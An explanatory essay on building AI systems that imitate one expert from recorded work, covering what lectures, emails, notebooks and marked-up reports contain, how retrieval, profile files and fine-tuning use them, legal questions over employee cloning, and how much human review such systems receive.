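# Learning an Expert's Skill from Recorded Work, and When to Trust the Result Without Supervision

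## What does it mean for an AI system to learn an expert's skill from a record?

Companies, universities and individual professionals now build AI systems from the material one expert has produced over a career, and let other people put questions to the system instead of the expert. This material is the expert's record, and it may include lectures, letters, emails, notes, or old cases with the expert's decisions on them. An imitator is an AI system built from the record to act or answer as the expert would.

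A fictional structural engineer is about to retire. She corrects the reports that inspectors draft after visiting buildings, and her firm then sends the corrected versions to the buildings' owners. She will leave behind 60 recorded lectures, 12,000 emails, her notebooks and 900 reports she marked up by hand. Her firm wants to use this record to build an AI system that imitates her and takes over the reviewing after she leaves, as real companies have already tried to do. The firm needs to know what a system can learn from this material and when, if ever, its reports should go out without a person reading them first.

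### What the record adds to

An imitator starts as a base model, a general language model that a company has already trained on a very large body of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. The trained model can write a plausible inspection report without having seen any of the engineer's work, because its training text very probably included building codes, textbooks on concrete and other people's reports.

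Her record is tiny compared with all that. The firm can add it to the base model by training the model further on her material, which changes the weights (fine-tuning). It can also set up a search that fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model with each question (retrieval), or provide a written summary of her methods that the model reads before it starts work (a profile file, also called a skill file). Whichever method the firm uses, the base model still does the reading and writing. Xiao Bo, an AI product manager interviewed by the Chinese news site ECNS, compares such systems to actors who play different roles with the same "brain".

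An imitator may therefore give a good answer without having learned it from the expert. If the engineer's imitator notices that a balcony has no drainage, it may have learned to do so from her 900 marked-up reports, or the base model might have noticed anyway. To find out, the firm would have to give the base model the same draft without the record and compare the two reviews. The same uncertainty applies to the AI versions of Harvard professors that company founders can now consult. According to Antena 3's *Universitatea Harvard vinde cursuri online la 699 de dolari*, these systems learned from the work of particular faculty members but draw on wider knowledge where it seems useful.

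The software around a model determines what the model can act on. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out delegated work, calls this software the harness. It supplies the model with context, runs its tools and keeps its memory. The same imitator can run in a harness that only shows its drafts to a person or in one that sends them to the client.

### Degrees of supervision

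Supervision here means that a person reviews an output before it takes effect and can change or stop it. Xu and colleagues use a broader term, verification, for any check of the work against the task's requirements, by a program, a person or another model, during the work or afterwards. A program can usefully confirm that every photograph in an inspection report has a caption, but this doesn't show whether anyone has considered if the crack in the photograph is dangerous.

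Under the strictest supervision, the engineer's successor reads every report before it goes out. This gives the successor a chance to catch each mistake, but the imitator saves little more than drafting time. Under selective delegation, the firm sends out routine reports unread and has a person review the doubtful ones. The reliability of this arrangement depends on how well the firm can tell which reports are doubtful, since a wrong report that shows no sign of error will go out unread.

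A firm might also read only a sample. Suppose one report in a hundred contains a dangerous mistake, and the firm reads one in ten, picked at random, before release. Out of 900 reports, nine would be dangerous, and the firm should expect to catch about one. Sampling lets the firm estimate how often the imitator errs, though this takes longer when errors are rare, and it gives little protection to any particular building. The next step beyond sampling is unreviewed delegation of the whole job, where every report takes effect without a person checking it first.

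How much these differences matter depends on what the imitator is allowed to do. Xu and colleagues distinguish the rights to ask for missing information, recommend a conclusion, release the result, and take on new commitments. In the engineer's office, these would cover asking an inspector for a photograph he forgot, proposing that the owner repair a beam within six months, sending the report to the owner, and promising that the firm will come back in the spring. Calling a system "unsupervised" is incomplete without saying which of these rights it holds, because a firm could reasonably let the request for a photograph go out unread and still have a person review the rest.

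### Knowledge, manner, judgement and quality

People who say that a system has learned an expert's skill may have any of four things in mind.

- **Access to what the expert knew.** The imitator can find and report what the engineer said about a subject, in a lecture or an email.
- **A recognisable manner.** It sounds like her: her phrases, her bluntness, the order in which she raises things.
- **Judgement transfer.** It decides new cases as she would have decided them, including cases that resemble nothing in the record very closely.
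- **Competence.** Its work is good by an outside standard, whoever's judgement it resembles.

Xu and colleagues' survey distinguishes professional competence, which concerns the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgement the system represents. Judgement and competence are the hardest pair to keep apart because people usually choose an expert for being good, and so assume that matching the expert means doing the work well. In the survey's example, two analysts given the same records may recommend different forecasts because they start from different assumptions or weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, but a system meant to represent one of the analysts is right about her only if it gives her forecast. A faithful system can also reproduce its person's mistake, so Xu and colleagues want evaluators to report agreement with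 the person's decisions separately from the quality of the work.

We can distinguish all four with a single inspection report. An inspector has visited a concrete car park and found a thin, rust-stained crack in a beam, close to the column that supports it. His draft recommends no action. Suppose the engineer has lectured on how road salt, carried in by cars, corrodes the steel inside concrete, but in practice she assumes that thin cracks in buildings of this age are old shrinkage, and would ask for another inspection in twelve months. Suppose also that a panel of independent engineers would want the concrete tested for salt now, and that the panel is right.

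An imitator with access alone attaches the relevant passage from her lecture on salt, correctly quoted, but leaves the inspector's recommendation of "no action" unchanged. One with only her manner also leaves it unchanged, but writes "Where is the photograph of the other face?" in the margin, exactly as she would have. A third cites nothing and writes like a form letter, but changes the recommendation to a second inspection in twelve months, as she would have. This is judgement transfer, even though the advice is bad. A fourth writes just as blandly and knows nothing she ever said, but asks for the salt test. Its work on this report is better than hers would have been, but it has learned nothing from her, and the base model by itself might do as well.

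Most real imitators will show some mixture of competence and fidelity, meaning how closely their answers match what the engineer would have said or decided. The firm has to decide which of these it needs. If the owner of the car park wants to know whether the beam is safe, competence is what counts. If a client has asked for this engineer's opinion in particular, say because she has handled its buildings for twenty years and it accepts her trade-offs between cost and caution, fidelity counts as well.

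Manner deserves some suspicion because it is easy to notice and seems to affect how much people trust the rest. Katharina Rings directs Foundry, the Harvard Business School programme that uses the AI professors. According to the magazine Entrepreneur, she said users seem to trust the AI more "if it is based on one specific person's input". Antena 3 reports that in the programme's tests, merely adding a professor's photograph to a chatbot increased engagement. The photograph contains no knowledge of how to start a company, so it cannot have improved the advice.

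### Who does this now, and who checks

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal communications. He first used the result, which he called the "Jeremy Allaire skill", to help him write drafts. He then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees so that they could try their ideas on it before bringing them to him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double*. Allaire could correct a draft before sending it under his name, but employees get the skill's answers directly and may drop or reshape a proposal because of them. The article does not say whether Allaire or anyone else reads these exchanges. Its only evidence of how well the skill matches him is his own impression that it captures the way he thinks and writes.

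Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management and writes a newsletter with more than 1.2 million subscribers, refers some of the people who want his advice to a chatbot called Lennybot. He made it with the start-up Delphi. Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025) covers the company's tools for creating and refining such chatbots. According to the newsletter Braun & Brains, Lennybot's record is the transcripts of his podcast, from which it assembles answers. When a reporter consulted it about an imaginary peanut-brittle company and named children as the customers, it replied that the real target was their parents. This is reasonable advice, but a base model with no material from Rachitsky might well give it too.

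Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day, according to The Straits Times. There is no mention in these accounts of whether Rachitsky reads them. At five minutes each, reading them all would take him more than eight hours a day, so it is hard to believe he checks every one.

Foundry, an eight-week online course, opened in April 2026 with AI versions of seven professors and senior lecturers, and 760 founders had taken part by late August (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Harvard’s $699 startup bootcamp has professors who never sleep*). Founders use these avatars to rehearse investor pitches, sales calls and board meetings, and can ask them for advice on a business idea. The course carries no academic credit and a rehearsal commits no investor's money, but an avatar can give bad advice that a founder may follow.

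The faculty volunteered, sat for interviews and recordings, and continue to give feedback. Whether anyone reads the conversations depends on the professor. Infobae's *Harvard hace clones digitales de sus profesores con inteligencia artificial* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, reports that Jeff Bussgang, a senior lecturer and venture capitalist, at first read his avatar's conversations but later stopped because he trusted Rings, her team and the algorithm. His colleague Shikhar Ghosh updates his own avatar whenever he changes his views, and gets an alert if a user tries to take it outside his field. These alerts resemble selective delegation, but would qualify only if someone stepped in before the user got an answer. Infobae does not report whether anyone does, or what the other five professors do with their avatars.

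Bussgang's trust does not rest on any published measurement. Rings has acknowledged that Harvard lacks long-term results comparing founders who practised with avatars against founders who did not. *哈佛“克隆”了7位名师* (李 and 王, 2026) describes an informal comparison in which the journalist Sarah Kessler pitched an "Uber for bananas", which would deliver bananas faster, first to Bussgang's avatar and then to Bussgang himself. Neither was persuaded. This is weak evidence that the avatar shares his judgement, because almost any investor would turn the idea down, and the Foundry team had trained its AI to resist flattery and challenge founders, so that hardly any idea wins approval at the first attempt. The other six avatars would presumably have rejected it too. A better test would use a pitch on which good investors disagree and Bussgang's answer differs from his colleagues'.

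The case closest to the engineer's comes from a gaming media company in Shandong province, China. An employee resigned, and with his consent the company kept an AI double trained on his working habits and conversations. According to ECNS, which links the technique to an open-source tool called COLLEAGUE.SKILL, the double can answer routine questions, organise spreadsheets, prepare presentations and send calendar invitations. The stakes are low, but sending an invitation is an action, and other people arrange their day around it. The company source who described the double conceded that it was not as smart as the real person. The source did not say whether anyone checks its spreadsheets or invitations before colleagues rely on them.

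The man has left, and he was the person best placed to recognise an answer he would never have given. David Joyner, a Georgia Tech professor who made an avatar of himself in 2025, told Osmonbekov that when an institution builds such a tool from existing content, without working closely with the person it represents, there is no way to know whether it represents that person. The engineer's firm can work with her until she retires, after which it will have only the lectures, emails, notebooks and 900 reports.

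## What do lectures, letters and notes contain, and what do they leave out?

The engineer gave the lectures to students, wrote the emails to people who already knew the building in question, kept the notebooks for herself and marked up the reports to get them ready to send. Each time she left out what her audience did not need, but an AI system learning to imitate her may need it.

### Lectures

A lecture sets out rules and the reasons for them in a planned order. Sixty lectures can teach an imitator the engineer's vocabulary, the mechanisms she thinks important and her favourite examples. But lecturers simplify. The beam on the slide has one fault, the photograph shows it clearly, and the students know there is something to find. A real draft may list eleven defects, most of them harmless, and the hard part is deciding which one deserves a second look. Lectures also include little about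 cases where two rules conflicted, or where she examined something closely and left it alone.

In *Smarter than a student?*, Fantozzi, Martuscelli and Schiraldi (2025) tested how well a system could answer exam questions from lectures alone. At the University of Rome Tor Vergata, they gave Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions from material its user uploads, about 120 hours of audio from a course on manufacturing systems, with no slides, notes or textbook. The recordings covered the same 60-hour syllabus twice, in 2020 and 2021, so that a passage lost to bad sound in one year might be clear in the other. The researchers then gave the system five exams of 50 multiple-choice questions each, with no question repeated, and marked them as they had marked the students' exams: one point for a right answer, a quarter-point off for a wrong one, and the total converted to a mark out of 30.

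NotebookLM scored between 20.55 and 22.8. The 553 student results had a mean of 17.44 and a median of 18.15. The system's worst exam beat about 70% of them, and about 14% of them beat its best. (The paper places all five scores in the top quarter of the students, but by its own figures that quarter starts at 21, so one score falls short.)

It is hard to tell how much the lectures contributed to this. The exam covered standard topics such as Little's law, which relates the length of a queue to the waiting time, and these were very probably in the base model's training data. The researchers did not test the same model without the recordings, but they did ask every question a second time, telling the system to base its answers on the audio. The average mark fell from 21.75 to 20.19 because the system left more questions blank. Perhaps some of its earlier answers had come from general knowledge.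 Fantozzi and colleagues suspect that the extra instruction made the system more cautious, but accept that they cannot tell for certain from their design.

The course normally examines students on a business case, and switched to multiple choice only because of the pandemic. Multiple-choice questions can show whether a system has access to what the lecturer taught, but give little idea of whether it would have handled the business case as he would.

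Lecturers also point at things, so a remark like "This one is worse than it looks" means nothing in a transcript to a reader who can't see the slide. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, measured the effect of such gaps. They collected 72 YouTube chess tutorials on 12 openings and had a system study 48 of them. The system made up questions that its language model could not answer unaided, wrote a sort of textbook from the videos, and kept a revision of a chapter only if the model then answered more of the questions correctly. The model's weights stayed the same. The researchers then tested the system on 110 questions drawn from the other 24 videos, each with a picture of a position.

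Without the textbook, the model answered 57.6% of the questions correctly. A textbook written from the transcripts alone raised this to 62.1%, and one written from both transcripts and video frames raised it to 71.8%. About two-thirds of the improvement depended on the frames. Chess questions that come with a picture of the board probably exaggerate the effect, but images should matter nearly as much in a lecture about cracks in concrete.

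The textbook also improved the model's play. In 240 games against a copy without the textbook, the model with it had the better position after three moves 69% of the time. This is evidence of competence at chess openings, but it doesn't show how faithfully the model follows any one teacher, because the videos came from many teachers.

In a second trial, on Photoshop tutorials, the system scored 98.7% on the questions it had used to revise its textbook but only 49.7% on questions from new videos, compared with 21.2% without a textbook. An imitator of the engineer could likewise do very well on questions about her lectures and much less well on questions about a building they didn't cover.

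### Emails and notebooks

Correspondence is closer to the engineer's actual work. In her emails she advises owners with limited money about real buildings, and she sometimes changes her mind when a test result comes back. An imitator can learn from them how she weighs cost against caution, and how firmly she states her views when she is unsure.

The emails leave out whatever both parties already knew. "Same as the last one, but get the salt figures first" was a complete answer for the inspector who received it, because he remembered the last one, had the photographs open, and had talked to her on the phone that morning. People also tend to write when something is unusual, so a system that learned only from her emails might overestimate how often car parks are in trouble. Some of her emails are also tactful. She may have told a client that a repair "could be worth considering" when she thought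 it was urgent, and then phoned to tell him so.

Her notebooks probably hold the most reasoning, because she wrote them for herself. They contain guesses, rough sums and possibilities she crossed out, none of which would reach a finished report. They are also the hardest part of the record to interpret. An entry such as "NE column, as Mill St? ask P." could mean that she suspected a fault she had seen before, but a reader can't tell from it what happened at Mill Street or whether P. agreed. If she dropped the idea the next day without writing that down, an imitator may mistake it for her conclusion.

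Zilberman (2025), in *AI-Based Reconstruction from Inherited Personal Data*, estimates that a productive researcher leaves about one million words of their own writing. He multiplies 209 papers, an average for highly productive scientists, by 4,539 words per paper and adds an allowance for emails. The estimate has not been peer reviewed. Zilberman also concludes that a million words would be enough to build an "electronic copy" of the researcher, but he bases this largely on answers from ChatGPT and did not test it by building a copy.

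Word count is a poor guide to how useful a source is. At ordinary speaking speed, 60 one-hour lectures come to about 500,000 words. If the engineer wrote 60 words on each of the 900 reports, her marks come to only 54,000, but the reports are where she made the decisions the firm wants the imitator to make.

### The marked-up reports

A marked-up report pairs an inspector's draft with the engineer's decision to keep or change it. From 900 such pairs, an imitator can learn which phrases the engineer distrusts, which defects she moves up the list, and roughly how bad a crack must be before she asks for a test.

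The pairs rarely include her reasons. They don't record the alternatives she rejected or what later happened to the building, so the imitator cannot tell her good decisions from her lucky ones. Unmarked passages are also ambiguous, because she may have agreed with them, thought them clumsy but harmless, or skipped them because she was tired or rushed.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The engineer could have filled the gaps described so far by writing more down. A more serious worry is that she could not have written down part of her skill at all. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic version of this argument in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Polanyi argued that they attend *from* the features *to* the face. They are aware of the features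 only through the face these form, so they have trouble listing them. Attending to the details may even disrupt a skill, as when a pianist starts thinking about his fingers. Polanyi accepted that people can sometimes identify the details afterwards, but he denied that a list of them could replace the act of putting them together.

Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. He rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult a rule well or badly, because they have to choose a suitable one and see how it applies. If doing this well required a further rule, and using that rule required another, nobody would ever get started. At some point a person must know what to do without consulting a rule. The engineer's maxim "ask for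 another photograph when a crack looks recent" is of little use to someone who can't tell when a crack looks recent.

Both arguments are reasons to doubt that a profile file can fully describe her skill. The people who build such files seem to agree. Gao Yuan, a programmer quoted by 刘 (2026) in *职场经验被AI“复制”，员工数字权益如何保护*, thinks a skill file can hold only the repeatable, describable parts of a person's experience.

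But an imitator can learn from what the engineer did as well as from what she can explain. Most people follow rules of grammar that they could never state, and language models have picked up those rules by predicting sentences. Similarly, suppose the engineer nearly always asks for a test when a stained crack is close to a column, but seldom when the same kind of crack is in the middle of the span. She may never have noticed this habit, but a system could find it in the 900 reports. Psychologists have been fitting simple formulas to experts' decisions in this way for decades. If a rule is "tacit" only in the sense that the expert cannot put it into words, a system can often learn it from a large enough set of decisions.

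The reply depends on having enough relevant cases. A defect that turns up in one report out of a hundred gives the imitator nine examples, and if she makes an exception for a third of them, it has three examples of the exception. The reply also assumes that the record contains whatever she was reacting to, and I think it fails there. Suppose 40 drafts contain the same sentence, "hairline cracking, no displacement", and are otherwise indistinguishable. She let 30 of them stand but asked for urgent tests on the other ten because she had visited those buildings and the concrete sounded hollow when she tapped it, a reason she never wrote down.

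From the record alone, the best guess for such a draft is always "let it stand", which is right three times out of four but misses every dangerous building. More data would not help, since 4,000 drafts with that sentence would only give a more precise estimate of how often she asked for tests. A system might also rely on something that happens to correlate with the hollow sound, such as the name of an inspector who covers the older buildings, and make mistakes when he changes district. The same problem arises with anything she saw, smelled or heard on site, or learned by telephone, unless it left some trace in the drafts.

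### What experts leave out when they explain

The builders of expert systems ran into these gaps in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system was a program that reasoned from hand-written rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to advise on bacterial infections, had several hundred. To get the rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, turned their answers into if-then statements, ran the program on cases, and went back to the specialists when the program reached a silly conclusion. The work was slow, and the specialists' first accounts were seldom complete enough for the program to work. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field.

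Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, later tried to measure how much experts omit. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), he and his colleagues asked expert trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the femoral artery. Some surgeons explained the procedure from memory, and others explained it while doing it on a simulator. A third group went through cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for drawing out the cues and decisions behind skilled work. The interviews produced descriptions about 70% more complete and accurate than the other two methods did.

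Clark has estimated elsewhere that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they explain a task unaided. He attributes this to decisions becoming automatic with practice, so that experts stop noticing them and don't realise their explanation is incomplete. The figure comes from small studies, many of them of medical procedures, so it isn't a reliable estimate for lectures on concrete. It may also be too low, because researchers generally judge completeness against a list pooled from several experts, which omits any step that none of them can put into words.

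The recovered material seems worth having. In *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training* (2013), Colleen Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon pooled studies of training based on such interviews. They found that people trained this way outperformed those with other training by roughly 0.87 standard deviations, a large difference.

Interviews work better when they concern a particular case. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method while studying fire commanders. The commander describes a difficult fire of his choice that he dealt with himself. The interviewer draws up a timeline, finds the points where the commander could have acted differently, and asks what he saw or heard at each one, what else he considered, and what a beginner would have missed. A commander who is asked how he judges fires in general tends to give a textbook answer, but recalling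 one fire can remind him of details such as the heat of a floor or an odd silence. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with nurses in neonatal intensive care and collected many signs of infection in premature babies that the medical literature of the time did not list.

In such interviews, people also give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. In Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but almost all said no when the researchers asked whether its position had influenced them. The firm should therefore check what the engineer says against what she did. A good place to start is the 40 drafts with the same sentence about hairline cracks. If she looks again at the ten she singled out, she may well remember the hollow sound,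 and the firm can then tell its inspectors to tap the concrete and write down what they hear.

Some omissions are deliberate. After COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a tool that turns a colleague's files into an AI double, became popular in China, the product manager Deng Xiaoxian released an "anti-distillation" tool for employees whose companies demand such files. It removes the useful part of a file but keeps the file looking professional. In a trial reported by ECNS, the original editorial advice was to open a feature with a character in a specific scene. The tool replaced this with the remark that openings can take different forms depending on the effect the writer wants. A company could collect hundreds of such pages and not notice for months that the useful advice was missing.

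### Who may use the record

Deng's tool is a protest about ownership, and the law on that is unsettled. In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, Chen (2026) calls employees' protections a "rights mirage". Privacy law covers only narrow kinds of intrusive collection, copyright and trade-secret law often favour the employer, and a contract may record the consent of someone in no position to refuse. Chen would allow distillation and cloning, subject to notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, and compensation. Chen argues that without these conditions, employees will share less of what they know and firms will bear part of the harm.

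Chinese scholars disagree about how far an employer's claim to tacit knowledge extends. Fan Wei, a professor of labour economics whom 刘 interviewed, thinks such knowledge belongs in principle to the worker and that companies should not take it by force. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, would let a company make reasonable use of knowledge that grew mainly out of its resources and the employee's core duties, much as it may use other work products. The company should need consent, and should have to pay, if the knowledge reflects the employee's own character and creativity. The engineer's habit of distrusting cracks near columns would be hard to classify, since she developed it over decades of paid work on her firm's buildings and it is also what makes her good at her job.

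Courts have so far dealt with the easier question of voices. 华龙网's *离职员工被前公司AI“偷声”合法使用还是人格权侵权？* (2026) reports a case from the Binjiang District court in Hangzhou. Zhou, who worked as a "virtual artist", had signed a contract that gave the employer all intellectual property from the job. In 2023 the company had Zhou record material for voice use and AI training, but gave no clear answer about a contract or a fee. After leaving in 2024, Zhou found that the company was using an AI version of Zhou's voice for one of its characters. The court held that owning the recordings did not give the company a right to make an AI version of the voice, because the public could still recognise Zhou in it. It ordered the company to stop, apologise and pay 20,000 yuan, a fifth of what Zhou had asked for. Neither side appealed. According to 骆's *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* (2026), the company had discussed permission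 with Zhou beforehand, and the court concluded that the company knew it needed separate authorisation and would have to pay.

A Shanghai appeal court went further on 29 September 2026, in a voice actor's case against a company she had never worked for. National Law Review's *Shanghai First Intermediate People’s Court Holds AI Voice-Cloning Platform Liable* (2026) explains that she did not have to prove which recordings the company had used, only that it could have obtained her voice and that the public would recognise it in the output. The company then had to show where its training material came from. It failed to do so, arguing that the employee who knew had left. The ruling may carry little weight as a precedent, but any firm that builds an imitator would be wise to keep a list of its training material.

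Both cases depended on whether people could recognise the person. That test protects a person's manner much better than their judgement. If an imitator made the decisions the engineer would make but wrote in a generic style, nobody would recognise her in it, even though it had copied her judgement, which is the more valuable of the two.

Rules on personal information may apply more widely. Fu Jian, a lawyer quoted in City News Service's *The employee quit but her AI clone didn't* (2026), says chat records, work emails and personal work habits all count as personal information under Chinese law. He warns that training on them without proper consent could bring up to seven years in prison. The rules are looser for material that is already public. Hunton's *China’s Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes* (2026) summarises guidance that China's Supreme People's Court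 issued on 7 September 2026. Under the guidance, developers may generally train on public personal information within a reasonable scope unless the person has expressly objected, but they need consent if the effect on the person is significant. The guidance also supports claims over an identifiable virtual likeness made without consent. The person cannot always object. The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) describes an AI double of the education consultant Zhang Xuefeng, which appeared soon after his sudden death in March 2026 and drew on his public interviews and writings.

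The engineer can consent only to the use of her own part of the record, and other people wrote much of the correspondence. Inspectors admitted mistakes to her, and owners told her what they could afford and which tenants were complaining. If Fu is right about work emails, their messages are personal information too, and the firm would need a lawful basis for using them. It could keep only her side of the exchanges, but then the imitator would have to learn from thousands of answers without the questions.

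## How is a record turned into a system that imitates the expert?

Once the firm has settled which parts of the record it may use, it has to turn those audio files, email threads, scanned notebooks and marked-up reports into something a base model can draw on when a new draft arrives. The options are retrieval, a profile file and fine-tuning.

### Retrieval

The firm first transcribes the lectures and notebooks, then cuts everything into passages of a few hundred words and labels each with its date, source and building. A second, smaller model converts each passage into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists, so a program can search the collection by meaning as well as by keyword.

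When an inspector submits a draft about a rust-stained crack in a car park, the program converts the draft into an embedding too and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. It gives the model the draft and the closest five or ten passages, and instructs it to rely on the passages and quote them. The model then writes its review. Its weights stay the same, and the program fetches different passages for the next draft. Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave the technique its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020.

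The search can easily miss relevant passages. The engineer's email "Same as the last one, but get the salt figures first" mentions neither a crack nor a car park, so a search about either will probably miss it unless the firm keeps each email thread as one passage. Splitting the record into passages can also separate a rule from its exception. An embedding captures what a passage is about but not whether the engineer still believed it, so an old lecture may outrank the email in which she changed her mind.

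Besides finding quotations, retrieval can also give the model examples to follow. If the firm indexes the 900 marked-up reports, the program can fetch the old drafts most like the new one, with her marks. This could transfer some of her judgement, but only if the search groups cases roughly as she would. The search may rate two drafts as similar because both mention rust, when she would have cared about what each beam was holding up.

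### Profile files

A profile file contains generalisations made in advance. Someone, usually with a language model's help, looks through the record for things the engineer does repeatedly and writes them down as instructions. One line might read, "If the draft shows only one face of a cracked beam, ask for a photograph of the other before deciding anything." The "textbook" that Zhao and colleagues' system wrote from chess videos worked in much the same way.

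*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese open-source tool of the same name builds such a file. The user provides an alias for the person, an optional short description, and the material. The tool accepts chat logs, work documents, email archives, PDFs, screenshots, subtitles and pasted text, and can import from workplace apps such as Slack and DingTalk. It stores everything as text in a local folder.

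A language model then works through the material on two separate tracks. The work track covers the person's procedures, technical standards, review criteria and rules of thumb, which the tool writes to `work.md`. The manner track covers how the person writes and deals with colleagues, which goes into `persona.md`. In one of the paper's examples, the work track for a software reviewer is a checklist that puts issues such as authentication and the exposure of sensitive data ahead of smaller ones.

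The tool generates three files from these two that an AI agent can load: `work_skill.md`, `persona_skill.md`, and `SKILL.md`, which combines both tracks. Two more files, `manifest.json` and `meta.json`, record how to install the skill, where its material came from and which version it is, so a user who corrects the skill can return to an earlier version. The engineer's firm would probably want `work_skill.md` alone. The reviews would lose her bluntness, but clients would be less likely to trust a review merely because it sounds like her.

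Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill faithfully reproduces the person or improves anyone's work, and they report no test of either. They report that by late May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and a public gallery of 215 skills. They treat these figures as signs of distribution, not of quality.

A test from another field suggests that a file drawn from an expert's cases can be better than one the expert dictates. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used 700 maths-tutoring conversations. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read examples and wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared these steps with a three-step framework that earlier researchers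 had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. They gave each set of guidance to GPT-4o and to about 90 novices, who then replied to new mistakes. Both did better with the steps drawn from the experts' replies.

The replies evidently contained something the interviews had missed, which fits Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. It is less clear that the missing part was judgement. GPT-4o also rated the replies on whether they were useful, caring and human-sounding, although the researchers checked its ratings against those of experienced tutors. The researchers' own analysis found that the extracted steps captured in particular how the experts communicated. Communication is a large part of tutoring, but a much smaller part of deciding whether a cracked beam is safe.

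### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a model, the firm first turns the record into pairs of a situation and the engineer's response. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call training on such pairs behavioural cloning and treat it as the foundation of imitation learning. For the reports, the situation is a passage from the inspector's draft and the response is what the engineer did with it. The firm has to include passages she left alone, or the model will learn to mark everything. For the emails, the situation is the message she received. Lectures and notebooks don't come with situations, so the firm might have a model write questions that each passage answers.

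For each pair, the model computes how probable it finds her actual words. The training procedure tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log P(her response | the situation)

The model predicts one piece of text at a time, so the loss is a sum over the pieces. Each piece adds −log of the probability the model assigned to it, given the situation and what the expert had already written. A loss of zero would mean that the model assigned every piece a probability of 1.

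Take the car-park beam again, where the engineer would have asked for another inspection in twelve months. Suppose she wrote "Reinspect in twelve months", and count each word as one piece. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sums look like this:

| Her word | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinspect | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
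| in | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| twelve | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| months | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole response | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.379 | 0.97 |

For each pair in turn, the procedure moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After several passes through the pairs, the model in this example would write her exact sentence about 38% of the time, up from 2%.

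The formula doesn't refer to the beam, so the loss would be exactly the same if the beam failed a week later. The independent panel was right to want a test for salt, but the pair contains only what she wrote. The probabilities of all possible first words must add up to one, so raising the probability of "Reinspect" lowers that of other words, very likely including "Test". If the base model leaned towards the correct advice, training on her record would make it less likely to give that advice.

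The loss also gives every word equal weight, which *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) criticises. Suppose one of her comments runs to 60 words and only one of them, "urgent", states the decision. Raising the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 100% lowers the loss by 2.3. Raising the probability of each of the other 59 words by a tenth, say from 50% to 55%, lowers it by 5.6 in total. The loss may therefore be falling only because the model is learning her turns of phrase. The firm could guard against this by giving the decision extra weight, or by training on the decision alone.

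Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing, so builders often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) explains that the correction to a table of d × k weights is the product of two much smaller tables, which together hold r(d + k) numbers, where r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

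LoRA's saving may come with worse performance when the skill involves many steps. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on every criterion in all three domains tested, with the widest gap in insurance, which had the most complex procedure. A larger r did not help. On travel tasks, the score for task success fell from 3.69 at r = 16 to 3.10 at r = 128. AI models did the scoring, and the size of the gap depended on which model was used. For insurance at r = 32, it was 2.17 points with Claude and 0.85 with GPT-4.1.

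*Making of #IAN*, an early first-person account by a doctoral student, describes what fine-tuning on a personal archive can produce. The student spent a two-week holiday training GPT-J, a model the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, on a decade of emails, chat messages and notes. These came to about 50 megabytes, or roughly eight million words.

The resulting system wrote much like the student's unedited notes, down to the thinkers it mentioned, and it once connected two ideas that the student did not remember connecting. It was poor on facts. When the student asked for the capital of Spain, it replied with more questions. When the student gave it the start of the sentence to complete instead, it answered Seville, then Madrid on the second try. It wrote plausible things about real people but had never recounted a real event. The student got useful text mostly by sampling several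 times and keeping the best. The student would not follow its financial advice, and would not let it answer anyone without first checking the answer.

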